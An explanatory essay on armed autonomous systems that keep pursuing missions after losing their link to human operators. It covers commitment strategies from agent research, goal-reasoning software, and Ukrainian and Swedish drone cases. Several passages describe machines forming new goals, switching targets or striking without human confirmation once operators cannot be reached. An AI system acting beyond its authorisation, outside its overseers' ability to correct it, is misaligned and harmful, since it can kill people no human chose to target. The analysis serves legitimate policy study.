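# Military autonomous systems that continue a mission without human confirmation: the design case and the risks

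## What it means for a mission to continue without confirmation

A military autonomous system is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or munition that carries out a task without a human directing each step. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, using sensors and software that interact with its surroundings. Most of these systems still depend on a radio link to an operator. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut that link, and some designs let the machine keep pursuing its objective when this happens, a property known as mission persistence. The dispute is about whether a cut-off aircraft should fire a weapon when that is the next step in its task. Hardly anyone objects to one that finds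 its own way home.

### Link loss and the four usual responses

The glossary of the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, divides the link into an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot. Losing either one counts as losing the link. An operator who loses only the downlink can still send commands but cannot see the state of the aircraft receiving them. If only the uplink fails, the operator may still see the aircraft's status but cannot command it.

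CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, lists interference, equipment faults, terrain and excessive distance among the ordinary causes of a lost control link. In war, an enemy may also jam the signal, or a force may switch off its own transmitters to avoid revealing its position.

Losing the communications link is a bigger problem for an uncrewed aircraft than for a crewed one because, as the FAA's *N 8900.227* (2013) points out, it has no pilot on board to see and avoid other traffic. Military drones depend on the link even more. Matthew Corbett, a US Army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, observes that in all but a few systems a human handles flight control, navigation, the camera and the final steering onto the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the link a tether, without which most of these drones crash or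 drift off course.

Designers therefore settle beforehand what the machine does when it hears nothing, its default on silence. They usually choose among four responses.

A drone that loses its connection can return to its starting point. According to its manual, a survey drone sold by Topcon does this if it is more than 20 metres above its take-off height when the connection drops. It stops, then flies straight back at its current height. The drones in DroneUp's manual turn for home after five seconds without contact. They keep flying home even if contact returns, until the operator steps in, so regaining contact does not by itself resume the original mission.

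A system that loses its link can wait, hovering or circling a fixed point, in case the link recovers. It can also land or shut down. The FAA glossary requires flight termination, the deliberate ending of the flight, if no link can be established. These responses often form a sequence. Under the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an instruction to air traffic controllers, a plan for link loss should include a route, orbit points, altitudes and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible.

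Or it can continue with its task, which is the response at issue here.

Even the cautious responses rely on stored information that may be wrong. TacLink C2's *Drone Lost Link Fail-Safe Configuration*, a vendor's guide for emergency services, warns that most drones record their home point when someone switches them on. If a crew switches on a drone at the staging area and then carries it 200 metres to the launch site, the recorded home point is wrong. If the command post moves during the flight, the drone returns to the post's old location. Civil regulators want predictability above all. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* reports that manufacturers and operators all use different procedures, so controllers on the ground cannot easily tell what an aircraft will do after it loses its link.

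### Which part of the mission continues

"The mission continues" can mean very different things, depending on which functions the machine keeps performing. Boulanin and Verbruggen recommend that diplomats discuss autonomy in weapon systems function by function, instead of discussing "autonomous weapons" as a class. Five functions matter for a strike: navigating, sensing the surroundings, tracking objects, selecting a target, and engaging it (using force).

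In a hypothetical scenario that Corbett wrote for the Modern War Institute, a group of reconnaissance drones continues its mission using only navigation, sensing and tracking. When jamming cuts the drones off, they switch to tasks that their unit programmed before launch. They visit a series of areas in order and scan the video for vehicles on a list. If satellite navigation also fails, they estimate their position from motion sensors and a map they build of the ground below. A drone that finds a listed vehicle computes the vehicle's coordinates, then flies back towards where the jamming began and on towards its operator until the link returns and it can report.

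A mistake anywhere in this chain may result in the loss of the drone or a wasted flight, but a human still receives the report before anyone fires because of it. Corbett therefore calls such unarmed work "less of a problem" than lethal force. He gives too little weight to his own qualification that the coordinates will probably lead another unit to attack. A sensing error can therefore cause deaths indirectly if the people who receive the report do not check it.

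When a machine selects and engages targets, its output is the attack, and nobody can call it back. Retired US general David Deptula, quoted by Task & Purpose, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it.

Real weapons can be hard to place on either side of this line. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, could pursue a target after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but a human had selected that target. Samuel Bendett and David Kirichenko, in a collection from the Modern War Institute (2026), suspect that many drones reported from Ukraine as autonomous killers do roughly the same, flying the last stretch to a target that an operator has approved. Other loitering weapons also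 attack without contact with an operator, but they select the target too. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that humans fix the time, the area and the category of target in advance, and the weapon picks the particular object.

A machine may be capable of actions that it isn't permitted to take. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. A system's permission state is the set of actions that its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. Most of the argument about link loss is about what should happen to that set when the radio link is lost.

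### The human's place, and three kinds of yes

Writers on these weapons usually describe the human as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot engage until the human approves. A human on the loop supervises a machine that will act unless the human intervenes. A human out of the loop switches the machine on and gives up control before it has selected a target. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably belongs in this last category. Just Security roughly matches the first two roles to categories in the US directive on autonomy in weapons.

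When the communications link is lost, a weapon with a human in the loop can no longer receive approval to fire, so it holds fire unless its operator had already approved the target. The operator of a weapon with a human on the loop can no longer supervise it or veto an attack. Unless its software changes its behaviour when the link drops, that weapon continues to operate as one with the human out of the loop.

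The phrase "human in the loop" also leaves unclear when the human decides. Authorisation is a human decision, made before or during the mission, to permit a specified kind of action within stated limits. Confirmation is a further human approval of one particular action just before the machine takes it. A machine that has lost contact with its operators may therefore be fully authorised to act but unable to get confirmation. If it carries out a strike, people can disagree about whether a human decided on it because some mean authorisation and others mean confirmation.

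Some writers think it is better for humans to decide before a mission than during it. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues against making an automated process stop at a crucial point for human input, because the human then sees only a narrow set of options. It proposes building commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and end state, into the algorithm beforehand. A study by CNA (2018), an American research organisation, offers some evidence that early decisions matter. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan began to weigh risks to civilians when planning operations, for instance by establishing what civilian activity was normal in an area. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. But those forces were human and could notice at the last moment that the plan no longer fitted, so their record supports careful authorisation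 without giving any reason to think it can replace confirmation when a machine is alone.

Re-authorisation is the renewal of a permission that has expired or been withdrawn. It can come from a human or from a rule that a human approved beforehand.

The more narrowly a human defines an authorisation, the fewer decisions it leaves to the machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, classifies weapons by target specificity, meaning how narrowly a human has limited the target by place, time and description, and by execution flexibility, meaning the range of actions the machine may start on its own. A missile fired at one group of aircraft has high specificity and low flexibility. A robot that may search a region for hours for a type of vehicle has low specificity and high flexibility, so it could get far more wrong after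 losing its communications link.

### Four kinds of mistaken belief

A machine's "belief" here means the stored information its software acts on. This information can be wrong in four ways, and the limits of place, time and description help to tell them apart.

Software misidentifies a target when it classifies one kind of object as another. Target-recognition software has existed since the 1970s, and in 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found that its performance dropped rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather.

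The machine may also be wrong about its own position. Jamming a satellite receiver causes an obvious failure. Spoofing is harder to notice because an enemy sends false signals that the receiver processes as genuine, which gives the machine a precise but wrong location. It may then recognise every vehicle correctly and still attack outside the permitted area.

Mistakes caused by outdated information are harder to see, because every stored fact may once have been true. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks which aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. This raises the question of whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks in the area, on the assumption that they belonged to the formation, when the human judgement concerned a group that no longer exists. A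 permission that stays in force after the facts behind it have changed is a stale authorisation. Older weapons have a milder form of the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service notes that people may come and go at a base between the launch of a cruise missile and its arrival. That gap can be much longer for a machine that can search for hours.

Last, the software may hold a false record of its own permissions. For example, the commander may have cancelled the strike, but the cancellation never reached the machine. This differs from a stale permission, which is still formally valid.

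### An invented case: the corridor

In a hypothetical case, a commander authorises an armed aircraft to strike armoured vehicles in a specified corridor of land for two hours. At minute 10, the aircraft loses its communications link. At minute 40, friendly troops and civilian tractors enter the corridor, with 80 minutes of the authorisation remaining.

All four mistakes are now possible. The software may classify a tractor as an armoured vehicle. Spoofing may have shifted the aircraft's estimate of its position, so that it attacks a neighbouring road outside the corridor. The commander may have sent a cancellation at minute 41 that the jamming blocked. Even if the aircraft identifies targets correctly, has an accurate position and has missed no order, its authorisation is out of date, because the commander granted it when there were no friendly forces or farmers in the corridor.

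Better recognition would spare the tractors, but it would remove only some of this danger. If the friendly troops ride in armoured vehicles, even a flawless classifier will detect armoured vehicles inside the corridor within the two hours, and every condition the commander wrote down will be met. An aircraft that flew home at minute 10 would have harmed none of these people, but it would also not have attacked any enemy armour that came down the corridor in the remaining 110 minutes.

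Existing papers disagree about such cases. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, retired general David Petraeus and his co-author, Flanagan, predict that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that autonomy has real value where communications fail but calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagement decisions. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urges governments to adopt stronger safeguards. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, recommends that the level of autonomy vary with the phase and complexity of the mission, while humans keep the power to redirect or terminate it.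 That power requires a working link, so a cut-off aircraft needs a rule already on board instead. *Synthesized Command & Control* similarly favors limits that apply continuously over occasional human intervention.

Applied to the aircraft at minute 10, these leanings harden into three positions:

- **Continue by default:** the aircraft should carry on with the task its commander authorised, strikes included, until the two hours run out or an order to stop gets through.
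- **Stop until a human decides:** the aircraft may fly, wait or go home on its own, but it should not use force until a human who can be reached has decided on that use.
- **Continue with permissions that shrink and must be restored:** the aircraft should keep working while its permission to strike narrows and then lapses as the silence lengthens or the scene changes, and should regain that permission only through a human or a rule that a human approved beforehand.

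## How a machine holds a goal and when it reconsiders

Whichever of these positions a military adopts, its engineers have to write a rule for when the aircraft's software gives up a goal. Artificial intelligence researchers worked out the basic options around 1990, in work unrelated to weapons. They studied simulated agents, which are programs that sense their surroundings and choose their own actions. An agent that reconsiders its goal at every step gets little done, but one that never reconsiders may keep pursuing a goal long after it stopped making sense.

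### Persistent goals

Much of this research describes an agent through its beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). Beliefs are the agent's stored information, desires are the outcomes it favours, and intentions are the outcomes it has decided to pursue. Rao and Georgeff (1995) call these the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. The terms come from human psychology, but a belief can be as simple as a table entry that lists vehicle 7 as armoured.

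The standard account of how such an agent sticks to a goal comes from Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. An agent has a persistent goal to bring about some state of affairs, p, if it meets three conditions:

1. It has the goal that p becomes true at some later time.
2. It believes that p is not true now.
3. It keeps the goal at least until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

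In the relativised form of the definition, the goal also has a reason, q, and the agent may drop the goal once it believes that q no longer holds. Suppose a drone has the goal of photographing a bridge because an enemy convoy is due to cross it. The drone may stop if it believes that it has the photographs, that it can never get them, or that the convoy has taken another road.

Cohen and Levesque formalised the philosopher Michael Bratman's ideas about what intentions do for people. Someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it, sets aside options that conflict with it, and checks whether an attempt worked, trying again if it didn't. A commander wants a drone to try again when it is in a valley where communications are jammed, but if the drone has made an error, it may repeat it.

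Cohen and Levesque define an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop that goal, and each of those conditions is a belief. A false belief can therefore lead the agent to keep or drop a goal wrongly. If artillery destroys a tank that a drone is hunting, but the drone's data still list the tank as intact, the drone keeps hunting. The drone can also stop too early, for instance when it hits a decoy and records the tank as destroyed.

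Under this definition, the agent may drop its goal when it believes that q is false. When jamming cuts the link, the aircraft may receive no information about q, so it doesn't form that belief and keeps the goal. An engineer could instead let the aircraft keep the goal only while it has current grounds to believe that q is true. The two rules give the same result when information is plentiful, but when there is none, the second rule makes the aircraft drop the goal.

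### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three strategies for keeping an intention. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent also drops an intention it no longer believes it can achieve. An open-minded agent also drops an intention it no longer desires.

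Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule differs slightly from Cohen and Levesque's rule. A single-minded agent drops a goal as soon as it stops believing that success is possible, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps the goal until it believes that success is impossible. An agent that no longer has a belief either way would keep the goal only under Cohen and Levesque's rule.

In the earlier example, an armed aircraft has two hours to strike armoured vehicles in the corridor. It loses its link at minute 10 and has no information that friendly troops and farmers arrive at minute 40. Suppose its goal is to destroy the enemy armour there.

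With blind commitment, the aircraft keeps this goal until its own records show the armour destroyed, even if it runs out of missiles or the two hours end. The time limit is part of the authorisation, not the goal, so the software needs a separate check that blocks any strike after minute 120. If the aircraft classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle and hits it, the software counts the hit as progress.

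A single-minded aircraft would give up after firing its last missile, or when it had too little fuel to search. If the engineers wrote the deadline into the goal itself ("destroy the armour before minute 120"), it would also give up when the time ran out. But it would continue if friendly troops arrived, because their arrival doesn't make a strike any less achievable. If they come in armoured vehicles, the software may treat those vehicles as targets too.

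Open-minded commitment seems safer because it lets the aircraft drop a goal that its commander no longer wants. However, if the link is lost at minute 10 and the commander cancels the strike at minute 41, the aircraft doesn't receive the cancellation and still holds the commander's earlier goal. Unless an onboard rule can change that stored goal, the aircraft behaves like a single-minded one until the link returns.

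A relativised goal could supply such a rule by making the strike conditional on there being no friendly troops or civilians in the corridor. An aircraft that recognised the troops or the tractors at minute 40 would then have grounds to drop its goal without hearing from anyone. Someone who wants the aircraft to continue by default after link loss can therefore still want it to stop when the condition fails. But if the software labels the friendly carriers as enemy armour and overlooks the farmers, the condition still appears to hold, and the relativised goal remains in place along with the other three.

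### The Tileworld experiments

These definitions specify what may end a goal but not how often the agent should check. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, describes a simulation built to study this question. An agent moves around a grid, carrying tiles to holes for points, while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. An agent that keeps walking towards a hole without checking may arrive after it has disappeared, but stopping to think about every change may prevent the agent from reaching any hole at all.

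Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents ranging from bold ones, which carry out their whole plan before reconsidering, to cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and found that commitment could make an agent more effective, but that its performance depended on the pace of change, how much information it had and how reliably its actions worked.

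In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge later ran a version in which the agent only had to reach the holes. The grid measured 20 by 20 squares. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 time steps and lasted for 240 to 960. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, with 25 runs per setting. They varied dynamism, their term for the world's pace relative to the agent's, from 1 to 80, and planning time from 0 to 4 steps. They scored an agent by the share of possible points it won.

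When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. When making each plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most because it made a new plan after every move.

Schut and Wooldridge's own proposal was an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. They borrowed the idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as one more action with a price. The agent should think when the expected improvement in its next action exceeds the cost of the time spent thinking. In the Tileworld this becomes a simple test. The agent keeps walking if

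distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last reconsidered.

If the average distance is 10 squares and about two new holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 5. An agent 4 squares from its hole carries on, while one 7 squares away reconsiders. When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent while making far fewer moves.

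In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack replicated Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment against 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agents outscored the least committed ones, and the difference was significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. Their advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank, but it never turned negative, which seems at first to contradict the crossover at 28. Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. In a faster world an agent has less time to spare for thinking, which favours commitment, but it also completes fewer tasks, so each opportunity it ignores is a bigger loss.

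The difference probably comes from how much time the agents lost to deliberation. Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent won in a fast-changing world when its planning took no time, while the least committed agent in Pollack's experiment had to interrupt its work to weigh each change it perceived. Pollack's strategy also includes an override that lets an unusually important option through, so even a strongly committed agent could still respond to some events. On an aircraft whose computer can replan in a fraction of a second, saving computing time is a weak reason for bold commitment, but asking a human still takes time.

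The scores themselves do not carry over to weapons, because an agent that walks to a vanished hole loses only a few steps, and nothing in the scoring corresponds to killing the wrong people. Schut and Wooldridge also let their agent see the entire grid and gave it the true average rate of change in advance, so it reconsidered with correct information. If a cut-off aircraft keeps consulting the same wrong data, it can reach the same wrong answer every time it reconsiders.

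### Goal reasoning, step by step

Schut and Wooldridge's agent reconsiders because the world has probably changed, whereas David Aha and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory built agents that reconsider when an observation contradicts their plan. Aha (2018) recommends this approach in *Goal Reasoning* for missions where the operator is not always available and nobody can list the right goal for every situation beforehand. Underwater vehicles are an obvious case because they may go weeks without contact.

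The group's simplest model, goal-driven autonomy, works as follows:

1. **Expect.** The planner produces a sequence of actions and, for each action, a prediction of what the world should look like afterwards.
2. **Detect a discrepancy.** After each action, the software compares its observations with the prediction.
3. **Explain it.** If they differ, the software searches for an event that could have caused the difference.
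4. **Form a new goal.** The explanation may call for a goal that the operator never assigned, such as retreating.
5. **Choose among goals.** The software ranks the new goal against those already waiting and sends the winner to the planner.

Aha's group installed such an agent on a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle and had it survey an area as if for mines. An unexpected surface vessel then came past. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, the agent noted a discrepancy, attributed it to a nearby vessel and continued the survey. If the vehicle also detected active sonar pings, the agent inferred that a hostile vessel was searching for the vehicle and sent it to a safe point. It resumed the survey once the pings stopped. The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay.

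This is encouraging evidence about the software's reasoning, but it shows almost nothing about its perception. Even in the bay, the surface vessel was simulated, and the software received ready-made labels ("engine noise", "active pings") instead of raw sonar. The engineers had also decided beforehand that pings meant the vehicle should retreat. The water was calm, and the missions were too short for the vehicle's estimate of its position to drift much.

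The group also wrote an agent to fly drones as wingmen to a human pilot in simulated air combat. It checks for seven kinds of discrepancy, including an incoming missile, low fuel, an enemy on its flank and an "opportunistic target". In 200 simulated four-against-four fights, it won 165 and lost 5 against an agent written with the help of former fighter pilots. It won 127 and lost 50 against a version of itself with all the main components simplified. With its full detector, it changed goals about five times as often as with a simplified one that looked only for incoming missiles.

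One of the most common reasons for those changes was the chance to switch to a better target. Reconsidering can therefore redirect a machine from a target that a human had in mind to one that no human has considered, as well as restrain it. Whether the machine may then fire depends on its permission state, which the engineers have to keep separate from its goals.

A later model from the same group adds options between continuing and quitting. It attaches constraints to each goal, such as a deadline, and tracks progress against them. If something goes wrong, the software can repair the plan, make a new one, defer the goal or drop it. Under this model, an aircraft over the corridor could defer its strike and keep watching, with the strike still stored as a goal.

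According to Aha, most goal-reasoning agents follow their operator's commands unless they are in a fully autonomous mode, for example because the operator cannot be reached. They may then consider other objectives within the operator's intent. Losing the link thus widens the range of goals open to the machine when nobody can correct it. This makes sense for a survey vehicle that has to save itself, but it is hard to justify for an armed aircraft without a strict limit on what the new goals may include. Aha himself calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained".

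### When the monitor shares the planner's mistake

If the software detects no discrepancy, it does not look for an explanation or form a new goal. In the underwater vehicle, the detector describes the world in the same logical terms as the planner. The software needs these shared terms to compare prediction with observation, but the detector can miss whatever they leave out.

The planner predicts armoured vehicles in the corridor. When friendly carriers drive in, the classifier labels them as armoured vehicles, which matches the prediction. The goal-reasoning aircraft continues its mission for the same reason as the blindly committed one.

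Spoofing can defeat the monitor in a similar way. If the planner and the detector both take the aircraft's position from one satellite receiver, a false signal corrupts the prediction and the observation together. The monitor might still catch a sudden jump but miss a slow drift, because engineers have to allow for ordinary noise. Aha's group built ranges of acceptable values into its predictions to avoid false alarms, and an error that stays inside such a range raises no alarm.

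Even if the detector works, the explanation can be wrong. When the pings stopped, the underwater vehicle concluded that the hostile vessel had left, but a vessel that had merely switched off its sonar would have produced the same silence. The air-combat agent allows for errors in what its briefing says about the enemy but assumes that the information about its own side is correct, and in the corridor that information is out of date. Its predictions also came from the same simulation software that ran the fights, so its wins are little evidence of how it would perform with an inaccurate model of the world.

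*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) formally describes machines that choose whatever action they currently believe to be best. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) In Rakow's example, a self-driving car has the goal of turning across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the other car is fast, because that car will have passed in time, but not if it is slow. The self-driving car can't observe the other car's speed, so it relies on the rule that red cars are fast and blue ones slow. But its colour sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so it initially plans to turn in front of a slow car and wait for a fast one.

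The car avoids the mistake because it has to drive one square forward before it can turn, and at that range its sensor reads the colour correctly. It then revises its belief and chooses the right action. A second look before an irreversible step can help an armed aircraft too, but only if a closer look can correct the error. Flying nearer to a friendly armoured carrier will not help if the classifier has no category for friendly vehicles.

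Rakow's framework also lets engineers at the design stage, or trusted sources during the mission, give the machine statements to treat as knowledge. In what she calls knowledge-consistent belief formation, the machine can only form beliefs that agree with these statements. If the commander entered "no friendly troops in the corridor" as one of them, an aircraft built this way could not come to believe that friendly troops had arrived, whatever its camera recorded, until the statement was removed. Rakow (2023) points out in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that such a machine has no access to the ground truth, so what it treats as knowledge is only firm belief.

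Given a model of the world, a set of sensors and a list of goals, an algorithm can check whether any way of forming beliefs would let the machine succeed. Before building an aircraft, an engineer could learn from this check that it needs another sensor. But the check covers only the situations in the model. If the model omits friendly troops arriving at minute 40, the design would pass even if it couldn't handle their arrival.

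### What current systems use

The ordinary survey and delivery drones described earlier follow a fixed rule when the signal drops, without weighing one goal against another. DroneUp's drones, which keep flying home after contact returns until the operator intervenes, come close to blind commitment with a human override. An early Switchblade 600 that pursued its chosen target after losing the data link also kept its goal, but outsiders cannot tell from that behaviour alone what would have made it abandon it. Manufacturers rarely publish such details.

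Newer designs combine learned perception with explicit goals. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) describes a shift from single networks that turn sensor data straight into actions to separate modules for perception, reasoning, decision-making and memory. Makers of self-driving cars adopted the single-network approach early on. Separate modules make it easier for engineers to trace where a decision came from and to add an exit condition, which is difficult in a network that has no explicit representation of a goal.

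Sifakis divides an agent's goals into two types. Transient goals, such as parking a car, end when the agent achieves or abandons them. Invariant goals are constraints the agent must always respect, such as never hitting anything. He also separates an agent's authority, meaning what it may do and what it may require of others, from its physical capabilities.

This suits the corridor better than any of the commitment strategies alone. Destroying the armour would be a transient goal, and keeping friendly troops and civilians out of the line of fire an invariant one. The software would check the invariant before every shot, however committed it was to the strike. But the check would rely on the same classifier that may have mistaken the carriers for enemy armour. Sifakis says safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around one in a hundred million hours of operation, which he considers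 impossible to reach at present with AI components.

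## The case for continuing when contact is lost

The case for having the aircraft over the corridor continue by default requires only that it do better than an aircraft that abandons its mission whenever it loses its radio link. An enemy with good jammers could cause that loss on most flights, so the software can fail more often than once in a hundred million hours and still be the better choice.

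### A stop switch for the enemy

If an aircraft stops attacking when it loses its link, an enemy can stop the attack by breaking the link, without having to find the aircraft or shoot it down. A single jammer can protect a stretch of road from every aircraft that follows this rule, even expensive ones.

Petraeus and Flanagan argue in a March 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, reproduced in QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), that losing contact is already a normal problem in Ukraine. They write that Ukrainian crews routinely launch machines knowing that the enemy will jam or spoof the link within minutes. Machines on both sides increasingly fall back on onboard programming and carry on until a human regains control or the mission ends. Petraeus and Flanagan expect a side that waits for human approval to lose, and the enemy can block that approval from reaching the machine.

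Heins (2018), a US Air Force major, had made a similar argument eight years earlier in *Letting Go of the Loop*, calling constant human control incompatible with a war in which both sides fight over the radio spectrum. He also warned that an enemy might hijack a weapon's control link instead of jamming it, and could then command the weapon.

Jamming does not always work. Some drones in Ukraine are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, as Corbett describes for the Modern War Institute. Petraeus and Flanagan themselves describe a December 2024 assault near Kharkiv, reportedly the first carried out entirely with unmanned machines. Human pilots controlled the machines throughout, and the brigade planned so carefully that it lost none to jamming. But a cable must reach all the way to the target, and a patrol that meets the enemy by surprise cannot plan that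 carefully. Jamming also stops only the functions that the rule halts when contact is lost, so an aircraft may keep watching and reporting after it loses permission to strike.

### How Ukrainian drones finish an attack

Many Ukrainian drones have a limited form of mission persistence called target lock. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, summarising a Business Insider report in August 2026, the operator finds a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The software then tracks the target and corrects the drone's course. If jamming cuts the video or control link after that, the drone flies on to the target the operator chose.

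Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that crews often lose the signal before impact. Jamming is one cause. Another is a steep dive, which can break the Starlink satellite connection used by the Hornet strike drone. A rule requiring drones to abort whenever they lose contact would therefore cancel some attacks that no enemy had interfered with.

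*Ukranian Drones*, a report from the front, *Ukranian Drones*, describes one such attack in 2025.

A soldier with the call sign Lipa switched a Bumblebee drone to software control. The drone lost its signal as it descended towards a building, but it kept adjusting its heading and speed and exploded against an outside wall. Human-piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

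How much this guidance helps is uncertain. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, writes in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes the hit rates in her report: 10–20% without the guidance and around 70–80% with it. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives 30–50% without it and around 80% with it. The two sets of figures differ mainly on unguided drones, so the hit rate rises at least three and a half times by Bondar's figures but less than threefold by Kirichenko's.

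It is unclear who counted these flights, which drones they compared or what they counted as a hit. Crews with the newer drones may also have had better training or easier targets. Bondar attributes the improvement to the drone no longer needing a stable link and no longer needing constant steering by a skilled pilot. Only the first reason concerns link loss, and the figures do not separate the two. A hit also means only that the drone reached its target. If an operator marks the wrong vehicle, better guidance makes the drone more likely to destroy it.

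The number of drones with this guidance is uncertain too. Breaking Defense (2025) cites Bondar's estimates that about 10,000 of them made up 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases, and that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. A year later, Petraeus and Flanagan still put the number of drones with AI-assisted targeting in the thousands, compared with millions of remotely controlled ones. Ukraine may have fallen far short of its goal, or Petraeus and Flanagan may have counted only more capable drones.

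According to Bondar, the software guides the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 1,000 metres in 36 seconds, so it hits the target about half a minute after the operator chose it. In the corridor, the commander may have given authorisation almost two hours before the strike, without specifying a particular vehicle. Ukrainian practice is good evidence for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a human has just marked, but weak evidence for letting an aircraft find and attack targets on its own.

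### Attacks without a marked target

A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls the current technology "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Bondar likewise said in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Ukraine had no "killer robots" on the battlefield yet. Two other cases more closely resemble the aircraft over the corridor.

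In June 2025, Ukraine secretly brought drones close to Russian airbases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. UNIAN, summarising a Business Insider report, wrote that the warheads then activated automatically when the drones detected targets. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, summarising the same report, wrote that the drones hit "designated" targets. A human may have picked out each aircraft beforehand, in which case the raid resembled target lock over a longer distance, or may have authorised only a category, leaving the software to attack anything that looked like a warplane. An airbase is also an easy place for such software, because parked aircraft are large and still, and few civilians go near them.

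The second case is a Swedish demonstration in early 2026, which the press reported in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a drone with software from the start-up Scaleout searched for about 200 seconds and ranked the objects it found. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle first, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds. Amir (2026) points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that humans had set the mission's parameters and that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

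The drone did not need to communicate during the mission, but a pilot stood by to take over, which requires a working link, so the demonstration did not test link loss. Scaleout later cut a connection in a test, but only to a laboratory computer, which kept detecting objects and sent its records when the connection returned. The demonstration flight also lasted only five minutes, which makes it a poor guide to a two-hour flight above a road that both soldiers and farmers use.

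In Scaleout's software, described in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a drone that loses sight of its target flies to the target's last known position and looks for it again. The software stores the time of the last sighting and its confidence in that sighting, which could help it decide when to stop searching. It can also switch to a higher-ranked target without human confirmation, as Aha's simulated wingmen often did.

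### The cost of asking

Asking for confirmation takes time even when the link works, and the delay can be a disadvantage in combat. Heins describes combat as a race in which each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. He expects some enemies to automate killing to finish first, and thinks the United States would then have to do the same or risk losing. Petraeus and Flanagan also want machines that can exploit brief openings before the enemy responds. But they warn that if the other side's machines respond just as fast, the two sides could escalate within minutes to a fight that no commander intended.

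Asking for confirmation can also give away an aircraft's position, because the aircraft has to transmit. Heins notes that an enemy can use a control channel to track it, and suggests that future weapons might carry a receive-only antenna for an abort code. A human could then keep a veto without exposing the aircraft, although a jammer can still block the code. Confirmation is harder to arrange because the aircraft must first send a description or picture of the proposed target.

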